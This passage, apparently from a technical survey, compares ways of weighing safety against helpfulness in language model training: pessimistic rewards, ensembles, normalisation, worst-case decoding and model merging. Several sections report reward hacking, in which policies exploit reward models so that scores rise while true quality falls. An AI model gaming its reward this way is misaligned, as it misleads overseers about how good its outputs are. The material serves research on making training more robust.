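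*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) compromises between average and worst-case performance by adding λ times the expected reward to (1 − λ) times the conditional value at risk, which is the average reward over a chosen share of the worst cases. Lowering λ from 1 to 0 shifts the score from the overall average to the worst cases alone. In the example, if that share is 30%, B scores higher unless λ is above 0.93. The paper warns against ignoring the overall average, since a self-driving car that did so might never merge onto a busy highway.

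It is debatable whether a developer should be risk-averse about w at all. If the combined reward already measures how good each outcome is, including the harm, a further penalty for risk counts the harm twice. A developer who thinks losing 0.46 is much more than twice as bad as losing 0.20 should arguably correct the scores instead of adding a penalty. One argument for risk aversion is that a wrong weight pushes every borderline response in the same direction, while errors in the reward model may partly cancel over many prompts.

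The case for caution changes if the distribution describes a population whose members disagree. C then gives 30% of people a reward of 0.36 by their own standard, and no later discovery will show that they were wrong. The worst-case rule protects the group the model serves least well, but lowers the majority's reward.

### A pessimistic reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that runs smoothly from the mean to the worst case. They start from a distribution p over the reward of a response and imagine an adversary who can replace it with a less favourable distribution Q. The adversary pays β times the KL divergence between the two, so large changes are expensive. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

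r̃ = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) }.

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward by exp(−r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives

log(Q/p) = −r/β − log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm under Q. Multiplied by β, it equals −E_Q[r] − β·log E_p[exp(−r/β)]. The first part cancels the expected reward in the adversary's total, which leaves

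r̃ = −β·log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the probabilities, so r̃ is the mean reward. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest reward, and r̃ becomes that reward. In between, r̃ is roughly μ − σ²/(2β), where μ is the mean and σ² the variance, and this is exact for a normal distribution. Earlier researchers had used the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty as separate rules of thumb.

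Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation that ends in the same formula with both signs reversed, β·log E_p[exp(r/β)], which rewards uncertainty, so the mathematics alone doesn't justify pessimism. They prefer the pessimistic version because training pushes a policy toward responses that the reward model overrates.

Their paper is theoretical and deals with uncertain scores. Applying the formula to uncertain weights extends that work, but the algebra is the same if r is the combined reward at each possible w. With β = 0.1 and the probabilities above, the pessimistic reward is 0.66 for B, 0.48 for C and 0.32 for A. C scores higher than B only when β exceeds about 1.2.

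The variance approximation shows that the rule penalises any response whose two scores differ, including the refusal, as low quantiles of a distributional reward model did. A response's combined reward changes by s − h for each unit of w, so its variance is (s − h)²·Var(w). The approximation is inaccurate when β is small. At β = 0.05 it gives C a reward of 0.21, although C's reward is at least 0.36 at both weights. The exact formula gives 0.42.

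Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small samples, because five reward models are too few to estimate the finer shape of a distribution. Even the variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%. This reason doesn't apply when the developer has written down a distribution over w, and the exact formula is then easy to compute.

β sets both the penalty on the adversary's changes in the formula and the KL penalty on the policy in training. Hahami and colleagues use one value for both, though they note the two could differ. If the reference model gives A, B and C equal probabilities and β is 0.1, training at the mean weight produces B 43% of the time and C 53%. Training on the pessimistic reward produces B 84% of the time and C 13%. At β = 1.2, where B and C tie, the KL penalty is so strong that each has a probability of 36% and A still has 29%. The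 point at which C overtakes B therefore matters little in practice when β is shared.

A more serious difficulty is that the formula treats each response separately. The adversary shifts probability towards w = 0.2 for the refusal and towards w = 0.8 for the full answer, even though the same w applies to both. A policy that gives A half the time and C the other half has an average reward of 0.56 at the lower weight and 0.59 at the higher one, so uncertainty about w barely affects its average. Applying the formula to that average at β = 0.1 gives 0.57, whereas averaging the pessimistic rewards of A and C gives 0.40. To avoid this overcaution, a developer would have to apply the formula to the policy's average reward over all prompts. That is harder to train on, because the reward for one response then depends on the policy's other responses.

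### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

Experiments on pessimism have mostly concerned uncertain scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human judgement, both to label the training comparisons and to measure later how good the chosen responses were. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

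They first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. With flipped labels, picking by the mean score eventually led to reward hacking, where the ensemble's score kept rising while the larger model's score fell. Picking by the minimum score or with a variance penalty avoided this. All three rules still ended well ahead of a single reward model, by up to about 75%.

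The ensembles were less effective in reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum reward or penalizing variance reduced reward hacking, but prevented it only with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got less encouraging results with comparisons made by people. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. On a summarisation task, the summary chosen from several using such an ensemble beat the original model's summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for an average single reward model. The plain mean usually did at least as well as the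 more cautious rules.

Even the best ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were in list format. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. A policy trained to write good summaries made them twice as long, and one trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. All the members gave these changes higher scores, so neither taking the minimum nor penalizing variance would have helped much. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on the same data extrapolate in the same way, so their scores differ little in places where all of them are wrong.

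Bayesian reward models are designed to give more uncertain scores to unfamiliar responses. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) train an ordinary reward model by adjusting a small set of added parameters, then place a normal distribution around the trained values. The distribution is wider in directions where a change would hardly worsen the fit. This gives a normal distribution for each response's score, and they subtract a multiple of its variance or standard deviation from the mean.

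Yang and colleagues wanted to reduce reward hacking. In one example, an over-trained policy answered a question about charitable companies by repeating phrases such as "quality and quality". The small reward model scored this response 7.1, while the larger one used as the standard scored it −0.9. When they used their method to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, the penalty considerably reduced reward hacking. They didn't report using the method for reinforcement learning.

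Later work makes it hard to name a best method. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several kinds of ensemble and Bayesian reward models on accuracy and calibration. The size of the underlying language model and whether it had already been trained as a reward model mattered more than the method used to estimate uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports better estimates of which scores to trust, but leaves broader tests of their effect on reinforcement learning to future work.

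None of these methods measures uncertainty about w. If 60% of pooled labels are about safety, every member of an ensemble learns from that mix, so they will tend to agree on the trade-off it implies. A developer could give the members different values of w, but would then have to decide which values to include and how probable each is.

### What happens when the scores shift or stretch

The rules above take each score's zero and scale as given, but separate comparisons for safety and helpfulness do not establish a common zero or scale for the two scores. Suppose the developer knows nothing about w and allows any value from 0 to 1. A response's worst-case reward is then the lower of its two scores, and its largest regret occurs at w = 0 or w = 1. The table shows how each rule's choice changes when the developer adds 1 to every helpfulness score or multiplies every helpfulness score by 3.

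| Rule | Original scores | Helpfulness plus 1 | Helpfulness times 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average, all weights equally likely | B | B | C |
| Highest worst case | B | A | B |
| Smallest maximum regret | B | B | C |

The shift raises the refusal's helpfulness from 0.1 to 1.1, so its lower score is now its safety score of 1.0. B's lower score is now 0.8, so the worst-case rule switches to the refusal. The shift doesn't affect comparisons by average or regret, because these depend only on differences between responses. Under the pessimistic reward, with w at 0.2 or 0.8 and β = 0.1, the shift reduces B's lead over the refusal from 0.35 to 0.02.

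Ensembles of reward models have a similar problem. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that each model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt, which makes the minimum and the median across models meaningless. They solve this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. This makes scores comparable between models that measure the same quality, but it doesn't establish that a safety score of zero is as bad as a helpfulness score of zero.

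One way to set the zeros is to measure both scores relative to a baseline response, but the choice of baseline can then decide which response wins. If the baseline is the refusal, B scores −0.2 on safety and C scores −0.8, so the refusal has the highest worst-case score, which is zero. Making B or C the baseline makes that response win for the same reason. When w can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the worst-case rule never prefers a response to the baseline if that response is worse on either quality. If the baseline is instead the average of the three responses' scores, B wins because it is better than that average on both qualities.

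Rescaling the helpfulness scores can change the choice even for a developer who only wants the average. With equal weights, B originally beats C by 0.70 to 0.60, but after the helpfulness scores triple, C wins by 1.6 to 1.3. The largest regret for choosing B also rises from 0.4 to 1.2, while for C it stays at 0.8, so the regret rule now favors C over B. The worst-case rule still picks B after the tripling, but it picks C if the original helpfulness scores are divided by 10, because C's lower score is then 0.10, compared with 0.06 for B and 0.01 for the refusal.

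### Voting and normalisation

Moral philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask how to act without knowing which ethical theory is right. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) turned some of the philosophers' proposals into training methods. They gave each theory a credence, meaning the probability that it is correct, and trained agents in small simulated versions of the trolley problem. In the basic version, a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes.

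The simplest method weights each theory's scores by its credence and adds them up, just as the combined reward adds up safety and helpfulness. When Ecoffet and Lehman multiplied the deontological scores by 10, the agent's decisions changed substantially, even though that theory's ranking of actions stayed the same. They therefore looked for methods in which a theory's influence depends on its credence but not on the scale of its scores.

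In one method, Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and its votes are weighted by its credence. The theories learn to vote strategically. In the basic trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always determined the action, however many lives were at stake. When a compromise was also available, the agent almost never chose it. If safety and helpfulness were the two theories voting on the cleaner prompt, the agent would probably rarely choose the limited answer either.

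The other method, variance voting, requires votes to reflect each theory's actual preferences. It chooses the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ·(Qᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the credence of theory i, Qᵢ is the value it gives the action, μᵢ is the average value it gives the available actions, and σᵢ is its typical spread between actions. Adding a constant to a theory's values or multiplying them by a positive number has no effect. Variance voting did choose compromises, and it took account of the number of people at risk. On the cleaner prompt, with equal credence in safety and helpfulness, it picks B both before and after the helpfulness scores triple.

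Its weakness is that σ depends on which options are available. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that both theories considered far worse than the alternatives. The agent never took this action, but in many cases adding it made the agent stop diverting the trolley. The doomsday action increased σ much more for the utilitarian theory than for the deontological one, so the utilitarian preference between the remaining actions counted for less.

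The same thing can happen with safety. A fourth response to the cleaner prompt, with a safety score of −2 and a helpfulness score of 0, would be worse than A, B and C on both counts. Adding it would raise the spread of the safety scores from 0.34 to 1.19 and hardly change the spread of the helpfulness scores. Variance voting would then pick the full answer, which is less safe, instead of the limited one.

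Removing such options first would work here, but it would fail if a theory with a tiny credence favoured one of them. Arrow's theorem shows that any deterministic voting method must let a single theory decide everything if it never picks an option everyone ranks below another and never changes its choice because of an added option that doesn't win.

Choosing at random among the theories avoids the theorem but creates a different risk. If an agent draws a new theory for each decision, and a theory with 0.1% credence favours a catastrophic action, the agent has a 63% chance of taking that action at least once in 1,000 decisions. A developer who drew a new weight for every conversation would face a similar risk if the distribution included a small chance that safety hardly matters.

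*Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that maximising expected value with credences that depend on the situation may violate the weak Pareto property, so an option can win even though every theory prefers another. Suppose one response scores 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the developer uses a safety weight of 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the second wins by 0.76 to 0.54, although it is worse on both. Using the same weight for all responses to a prompt prevents this.

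### Normalisation in language model training

Developers already use something close to variance voting. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. With two rewards, GRPO ordinarily adds them up and then divides by the standard deviation of the total, so the reward with the larger scale has more influence. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardises each reward separately within the group before applying the weights. This produced better models than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose by up to 6.3%.

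GDPO removes the arbitrary scale but still depends on irrelevant options, because it calculates the spread from whatever responses the policy happens to sample. If a group consists of A, B and C, GDPO with equal weights reinforces B most. If the group also contains the useless and dangerous fourth response, GDPO reinforces C most. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that two responses with the same weighted sum of rewards can receive different training signals under separate normalisation. The paper presents this as an advantage, because the training signal keeps more information about each reward. However, it also means that the effective weight varies from prompt to prompt, even if the developer has chosen w carefully.

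When a user asks for a soup recipe, every response may be completely safe, so their safety scores differ only because of small errors in the reward model. Normalising safety and helpfulness scores separately enlarges these errors until they have the same spread as real differences in helpfulness. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains more generally that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable but does harm when they are noisy and close together. In its experiments with a learned reward model, leaving out the division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses.

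Normalised weights may not produce the intended priorities either. The GDPO experiments showed that a model often concentrates on whichever reward is easier to raise, even if the other has a larger weight. Counting the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold was more reliable, and partly replaces the weight with a limit. *CorrGRPO* (2026) uses the correlations between rewards to change the divisor and leaves their sum unchanged. This can keep a reward with a large scale from dominating the size of the training steps, but that reward still dominates the sum.

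Instead of normalising, Ecoffet and Lehman mention looking for a common scale by asking people. Experts could state values directly, or a researcher could infer the scale from the actions they choose in a range of cases. For safety and helpfulness, labels that weigh the two against each other provide the common scale, because the estimated weight adjusts to the scales of the scores. An estimate of w, or a distribution over it, therefore applies only to one particular pair of reward models, and a developer who retrains them has to estimate it again.

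## Training and decoding against the worst-case weight

A developer with no estimate of w can still prepare for the weight under which the model would score worst. In the earlier comparison of decision rules, which had three fixed responses, simple arithmetic is enough to find that weight. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so the developer needs an algorithm that searches for the worst weight during training or decoding.

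### A game between the policy and the weight

The worst-case rule is equivalent to a two-player game in which one player picks the policy to maximize the combined reward and an adversary picks the weight w to minimize it. In the household cleaners example, suppose w can be anything from 0 to 1. The refusal (A) scores 1.0 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, the limited answer (B) 0.8 and 0.6, and the full answer (C) 0.2 and 1.0. If the first player must commit to a single response before the adversary chooses, the best choice is B, and the adversary then picks w = 0, giving a reward of 0.6. If the adversary must choose first, the best choice is w = 0.4, where B and C tie at 0.68.

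The order of moves matters here only because the first player had to pick a single response. A policy that gives B 80% of the time and C 20% averages 0.68 on both safety and helpfulness, so its reward is 0.68 at every w, even if the adversary moves second. In general, the minimax theorem guarantees that the order makes no difference, provided the reward is linear in the weights and concave in the policy. This holds when policies may randomise, with or without a KL penalty. Swapping the order is useful because training a policy for a known weight is a standard problem, which leaves only a search over weights.

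The solution tends to equalise the objectives, which Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) call the equaliser rule in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. If the policy did better on helpfulness than on safety, the adversary would raise w, the weight on safety, and the best reply would be a safer policy. This continues until the two averages match, unless one objective stays ahead even with no weight on it. For example, every response to a request for a soup recipe is safe, so the adversary puts all the weight on helpfulness.

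### Choosing the weight for every block of text

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, play this game while the model writes, without changing its parameters. Their method, Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), needs a value function for each objective. This is a small network that reads an unfinished response and predicts the score it would get if the reference model completed it. With V_s and V_h for the predicted safety and helpfulness, the problem at each step is

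max over π, min over w of { λ·[w·V_s(π) + (1 − w)·V_h(π)] − KL(π‖π_ref) }.

Here π is a distribution over the next piece of text, z, and λ is the inverse of β, so a large λ means a weak KL penalty. After the swap, the best policy for a given w has the same form as in ordinary training:

π_w(z) ∝ π_ref(z)·exp(λ·[w·V_s(z) + (1 − w)·V_h(z)]).

Substituting this policy back into the objective leaves only the logarithm of the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The adversary therefore solves

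w* = argmin over w of log E[exp(λ·[w·V_s(z) + (1 − w)·V_h(z)])],

where the expectation is over text from the reference model. This function is convex, so gradient descent can find the global minimum. The search is also small, with one weight per objective. The derivative with respect to w is λ times the gap between the policy's average safety and average helpfulness, which is why the two are equal at any minimum strictly between 0 and 1.

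RMOD approximates this solution block by block. The reference model proposes 16 candidates for the next 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the value functions score each one. The algorithm starts with equal weights and takes a set number of gradient steps, which shift weight towards objectives with low predicted values. It then appends the candidate with the highest weighted value and repeats the process for the next block.

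Appending the top candidate drops the randomisation that the theory relies on. Park and colleagues illustrate the problem with three actions that score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. At the worst-case weights, which are equal, the first two actions each score 1.5 and the third scores 1. But each of the first two scores zero on one objective, and only an even mix of them averages 1.5 on both. Park and colleagues solve this by rewarding the policy for spreading its probability across actions. RMOD can partly correct an early imbalance because it recalculates the weights after each block. In one response that Son and colleagues trace, most of the weight went to truthfulness in the first two blocks, and some of it moved to safety later.

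### What lambda does

Son and colleagues say λ controls how concentrated the weights are. They tried values from 0.1 to 10 and found that RMOD behaved much like decoding with equal weights when λ was low. When λ was high, RMOD put most of the weight on the lower-scoring objective, which was harmlessness.

The exact solution doesn't follow this pattern on the cleaner prompt. The table assumes a reference model that gives A, B and C equal probabilities.

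| λ | Worst-case w | Average safety | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

When λ is 0.1, the policy can hardly move away from the reference model, so the adversary puts all the weight on helpfulness, the objective on which the reference model does worse. A larger λ lets the policy adapt to the weights, so the adversary has to balance them between the two objectives.

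The difference probably arises because RMOD stops its search early. The search starts from equal weights, and the size of each step grows with λ, so at a low λ the weights barely move. At a high λ, the steps can be large enough to move them most of the way to one end. The control works in practice, but a developer who ran the search to completion might see quite different behaviour at low λ.

### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

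Son and colleagues tested RMOD on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the reference model and λ at 0.5. GPT-4o scored each response once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A method wins on a prompt if the lower of its two scores is higher than the reference model's lower score. The distilled version in the table is a copy of Gemma fine-tuned on RMOD's responses to 16,000 prompts, so it needs no value functions when it runs.

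| Method | Worst-case win rate | KL divergence from the reference model | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% | at most 27.7 | 3.28 |
| Distilled RMOD | 57.9% | 8.5 | 0.32 |
| Same decoder, equal weights | 57.6% | at most 28.1 | 3.14 |
| GRPO training, equal weights | 54.6% | 336 | 0.32 |
| DPO training, equal weights | 52.8% | 0.6 | 0.32 |

Decoding takes less than 4.5% longer when the decoder has to find the weights than when they are fixed. Both decoders are about ten times slower than ordinary generation, but the distilled version avoids this slowdown.

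RMOD's win rate was only about 1.5 percentage points higher than that of equal weights, which is about one standard error for a win rate near 59% on 1,024 test prompts. An even simpler method came closer to RMOD, winning 58.5% of the time. It generated 16 complete responses and kept the one with the highest helpfulness score, ignoring harmlessness. RMOD's lead is clearer on the reward models' scores, which it was built to raise. Its worst-case reward was 1.27, compared with 1.12 for equal weights.

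The comparison with equal-weight training is harder to interpret. With a KL divergence of 336, the GRPO model had moved extremely far from the reference model, so a stronger KL penalty might have improved it. The distilled model also learned by imitation rather than by reinforcement, as the GRPO model did. A fairer test of the worst-case rule would distil the equal-weight decoder in the same way.

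Son and colleagues print two pairs of responses, and neither shows a trade-off between the average score and the minimum score. In one pair, which answers a question about the ugliest part of the model's body, the equal-weight response scored 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness, while RMOD's scored 1.41 and 1.15. RMOD's response has the higher minimum and also the higher average, which equal-weight decoding is meant to maximize. In the other pair, RMOD's response was better on both scores.

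### More objectives

The case for the rule is stronger with more objectives. On UltraFeedback, a set of general prompts, Son and colleagues used five scores: safety, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Decoding with equal weights sacrificed safety to raise the other scores. RMOD raised the worst score, safety, with less damage to the rest. Equal weights give safety a fifth of the total, and adding more measures of quality would shrink that share. The worst-case rule avoids this problem because listing the same objective twice doesn't change the lowest score.

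In a third experiment, the model had to comment on a situation in one sentence, and another model estimated how far the comment supported values such as autonomy, justice and compassion. RMOD had a higher worst-case score than equal weights for every number of values tested, up to ten. Both methods did worse as the number grew. Some decline is unavoidable, because adding an objective can lower the best achievable worst case but never raise it. Some values were also harder to satisfy than others, since the worst-case score with only two values was lower when Son and colleagues added the values in reverse order.

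### The worst-served group of people

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier applied the rule in training, to protect groups of people instead of objectives. Each group has its own reward model, which may already weigh safety against helpfulness, so a group plays the same role as one value of w. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to increase that group's reward.

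Chakraborty and colleagues infer each labeller's group from that person's choices. They assign each labeller to the reward model that makes those choices most probable, retrain each reward model on its labellers' choices, and repeat. In a test with 60 labellers simulated by GPT-4 in two groups, the method put everyone in the right group after four rounds. It requires several choices from each identifiable person, and someone has to set the number of groups.

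They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three pairs of groups and measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured it over the original model. Under the worst-case rule, the win rates for the first pair were 57.5% and 60.0%. A model trained on one pooled reward, with ten times as many labellers from the first group, scored 55.1% and 45.1%. In all three pairs, the minority's win rate was 10 to 15 points higher under the worst-case rule than with the pooled reward. The test used only 50 prompts, so any one of these gaps is uncertain.

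The rule protects a group's average over all prompts, so the model could serve a group that cares most about safety badly on borderline prompts if it serves that group well elsewhere. RMOD is stricter because it balances the objectives within each response.

### The lowest score as a training signal

Training a model on its lowest score doesn't always raise that score. Wang, Gui and colleagues (*MPO*, 2025) used the MaxMin-RLHF rule to train a Qwen model on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With the stronger of two KL penalties, the lowest of its three win rates against the original model was 46.1%. Averaging the parameters of three single-objective models with equal weights gave 50.0%. Reward models guided the training but GPT models judged the results, so training may have raised the lowest reward without raising the lowest win rate.

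A related rule uses the lower of each response's two scores, instead of the lower of two averages. Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, sample eight responses and train with DPO to prefer the one whose lower score is highest over the one whose lower score is lowest. This prevents a policy from offsetting one extreme with another. On the cleaner prompt, a policy that refuses half the time and answers in full the other half averages 0.60 for safety and 0.55 for helpfulness, but the lower scores of its responses average only 0.15, compared with 0.6 for B.

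The minimum is one end of a family of rules, the power means:

M_p = ((sᵖ + hᵖ) / 2)^(1/p).

At p = 1, the power mean of s and h is their plain average. As p approaches 0, it becomes √(s·h), which ranks responses exactly as the product reward used for GPT-5 does. As p goes to minus infinity, it becomes the lower score. A developer can therefore use p to choose how heavily to penalise imbalance between the two scores.

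Tu and colleagues scored responses in emotional-support conversations for practical progress and for warmth. Training raised the lower of the two scores from 0.37 to 0.64 on average. The baseline was the model before this training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using the minimum from the effect of DPO in general. The same AI judge also picked the training pairs and scored the results. Son and colleagues used the minimum to choose between complete responses, and the worst-case win rate fell from 54.2% with eight candidates to 52.6% with 16. They attribute the fall to over-optimising the harmlessness reward model.

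Even a rule that favours the weakest objective may not stop it from falling during training. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared nine ways of combining rewards, including a smooth version of the Chebyshev rule, which concentrates on the largest weighted shortfall. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model to solve mathematics problems accurately, clearly and concisely. Under the Chebyshev rule, accuracy ended at 44%, above the weighted sum's average of 36% but at least 10 points below its own peak. On a Qwen3 model of similar size, only the weighted sum had this problem, so the choice of model mattered as much as the rule.

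### Keeping the weights near a starting guess

A developer often has a rough idea of the weight, which the pure worst-case rule throws away. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, let the adversary move the weights away from a starting guess but charge for the distance. At each token, the adversary minimises

Σₖ wₖ·Rₖ + τ·KL(w‖w_init),

where Rₖ measures how well the response so far satisfies objective k. The solution is

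wₖ ∝ w_init,ₖ·exp(−Rₖ/τ).

This is the same calculation as in the pessimistic reward of Hahami and colleagues, with the starting weights in place of the probabilities. Suppose a developer starts with a safety weight of w = 0.8, and the response so far scores 1 point higher on safety than on helpfulness. The safety weight falls to 0.60 with τ = 1, but only to 0.78 with τ = 10. An infinite τ would keep the starting weights, and a τ near zero would put all the weight on the objective that is furthest behind.

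MATO needs no reward models. It measures an objective by describing it in a prompt and computing how much the description raises each token's probability. These measurements add up over the response, so a persistent gap can change the weights a lot by the end even though τ stays fixed.

Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 queries, each with four stated preferences covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. With Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest of the four scores averaged 3.22 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for the best alternative and 2.96 for simply listing the preferences in the prompt. Moving the weights accounts for only part of this improvement. In a test with a much smaller model, fixing the weights at their starting values lowered the worst score from 1.87 to 1.80. The lowest score doesn't show which preference it belongs to, so these results don't show how the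 model handled conflicts between harmlessness and the other preferences.

An adversary can also choose which weights to train on. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) does this for a model that takes the weight as an input.

### Whether the lowest score deserves the attention

The worst-case rule doesn't require the developer to choose a weight, but it still uses one. On the cleaner prompt, with no KL penalty, it acts as if w were 0.4, the weight at which the best available response scores lowest. Because the rule ignores probabilities, even a developer who is 95% sure that w is 0.8 gets a mixture of B and C instead of a refusal. Limiting the adversary to plausible weights helps. If w must be between 0.5 and 0.8, the rule always gives B, and if w must be between 0.75 and 0.9, it gives a refusal.

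Clearly harmful requests are a more serious problem. Suppose someone asks how to make a nerve agent. A refusal scores 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, a full answer scores 0 and 1, and a vague answer scores 0.4 on both. The rule never selects refusal alone, because a refusal's lowest score is zero. It selects the vague answer if limited to one response. If randomising is allowed, it gives the full answer half the time and refuses the other half. Giving good refusals credit for helpfulness can avoid this. The reward model that Son and colleagues used seems to do so, at least sometimes. When a user asked for a bad word, RMOD declined and suggested other topics, and the response scored 1.52 for helpfulness.

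As the earlier comparison of decision rules showed, the worst-case choice also depends on where each score has its zero. Wang and colleagues point out that if one objective's reward is lower than another's for every response, the first largely determines the policy and the second hardly counts. Their remedy is to subtract from each reward

β·log E[exp(r/β)],

with the expectation over the reference model's responses. This amount equals the best penalised reward that any policy could reach on that objective alone. The rule therefore no longer maximises the lowest score but minimises the largest regret.

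The subtraction cancels any constant added to a score, but the result still depends on the scores' scales, as regret did in the earlier comparison. Park and colleagues note that multiplying the objectives by different constants before taking the minimum moves the solution along the Pareto front. Choosing the units of the two scores is therefore another way of choosing the weight.

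## Keeping several models for different weights

A developer who can't settle on a weight can train models at several weights and choose among them after seeing how each one behaves. Comparing two answers to the same prompt is usually easier than deciding whether safety should count for 0.4 or 0.6. In the earlier example where w was either 0.2 or 0.8, keeping both the refusal (A) and the full answer (C) until the weight became clear would raise the expected reward from 0.696 to 0.834.

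The simplest way to build such a set is to train one model per weight. Zhou and colleagues do this with a version of DPO, and reinforcement learning on the combined reward works too. The method assumes only that each run gets close to the best policy for its weight, but it takes a lot of compute. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) warn in *Rewarded soups* that a small change in the weights can change the best policy a lot, so the weights have to be close together. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, two objectives take 11 runs and three take 66.

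### Averaging the parameters of experts

Rame and colleagues train only one expert per objective, all from the same starting model. To get a model for weight w, they average the experts' parameters:

θ_w = w·θ_s + (1 − w)·θ_h,

where θ_s belongs to the safety expert and θ_h to the helpfulness expert. Averaging takes almost no compute, so a developer can try any number of weights after two training runs. BPM, the method that infers a user's weights from choices, builds its models in this way.

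It isn't obvious that averaging parameters should work, because a network's output is not a linear function of them. Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses. One is that a merged model scores at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the experts' scores. The other is that no model from the same training procedure dominates the merged ones. Both depend on the experts staying close to a shared, pretrained starting point, since over short distances averaging parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging predictions. Networks trained from scratch end up too far apart. Averaging can fail even when two models behave identically. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, point out that reversing the signs of two matrices in an attention layer leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, because the signs cancel,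 but averaging the altered model with the original gives a bad model.

In the *Rewarded soups* experiments, merging did about as well as separate runs. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarised news, the area between the front and an ideal point was 0.367 for merged models and 0.340 for separate runs, where smaller is better. On Reddit posts, merged models did slightly better, with 1.176 compared with 1.186. The experiments with a conversational assistant are less relevant than they sound, because all the reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and none represented safety.

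Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give a small example in which merging fails. A "model" has two parameters, x and y, and the two rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The experts end up at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so merging them with equal weights gives a model at (2, 0). The best model for equal weights is at (2, −0.6), because the second reward falls four times as steeply as the first when y moves away from its optimum. The average reward is −3.5 for the merged model and −2.6 for the best one.

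Their remedy is to train the models on mixed rewards in the first place. In the example, one model uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other uses 0.4 and 0.6. Averaging these two gives (2, −0.58), which is almost exactly right. For other weights, the method solves for the merging coefficients that reproduce the desired weights. If b is the larger share in each mixture, the coefficient on the model that favours safety is

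(w − (1 − b)) / (2b − 1).

With b = 0.6 and w = 0.5, each model gets a coefficient of 0.5. With w = 0.8, the coefficients are 2 and −1, so the method extrapolates beyond both models.

Extrapolation assumes that the best parameters move in a straight line as the weight changes, and in the example they don't. When only the first reward counts, the coefficients are 3 and −2, and the resulting model has a y of 0.06, while the best value is 1. It scores −0.87 on that reward, and the ordinary expert scores 0. Mixed-reward models can therefore be better near the middle of the range and worse at its ends.

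On helpfulness and harmlessness with Llama 2 7B, the new method still had the best front overall, covering an area of 1.24 compared with 1.06 for *Rewarded soups* (larger is better). Part of this lead may come from an extra step, in which Xie and colleagues pushed their merged models further from the starting model, because that step improved the front on this task. Reward models did all the scoring on this task. On a question-answering task, the merged models beat separate runs for two of three pairs of objectives. That could not happen if each separate run had found the best policy for its weight, so the assumption behind one run per weight can also fail.

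### Previews from Bayesian merging

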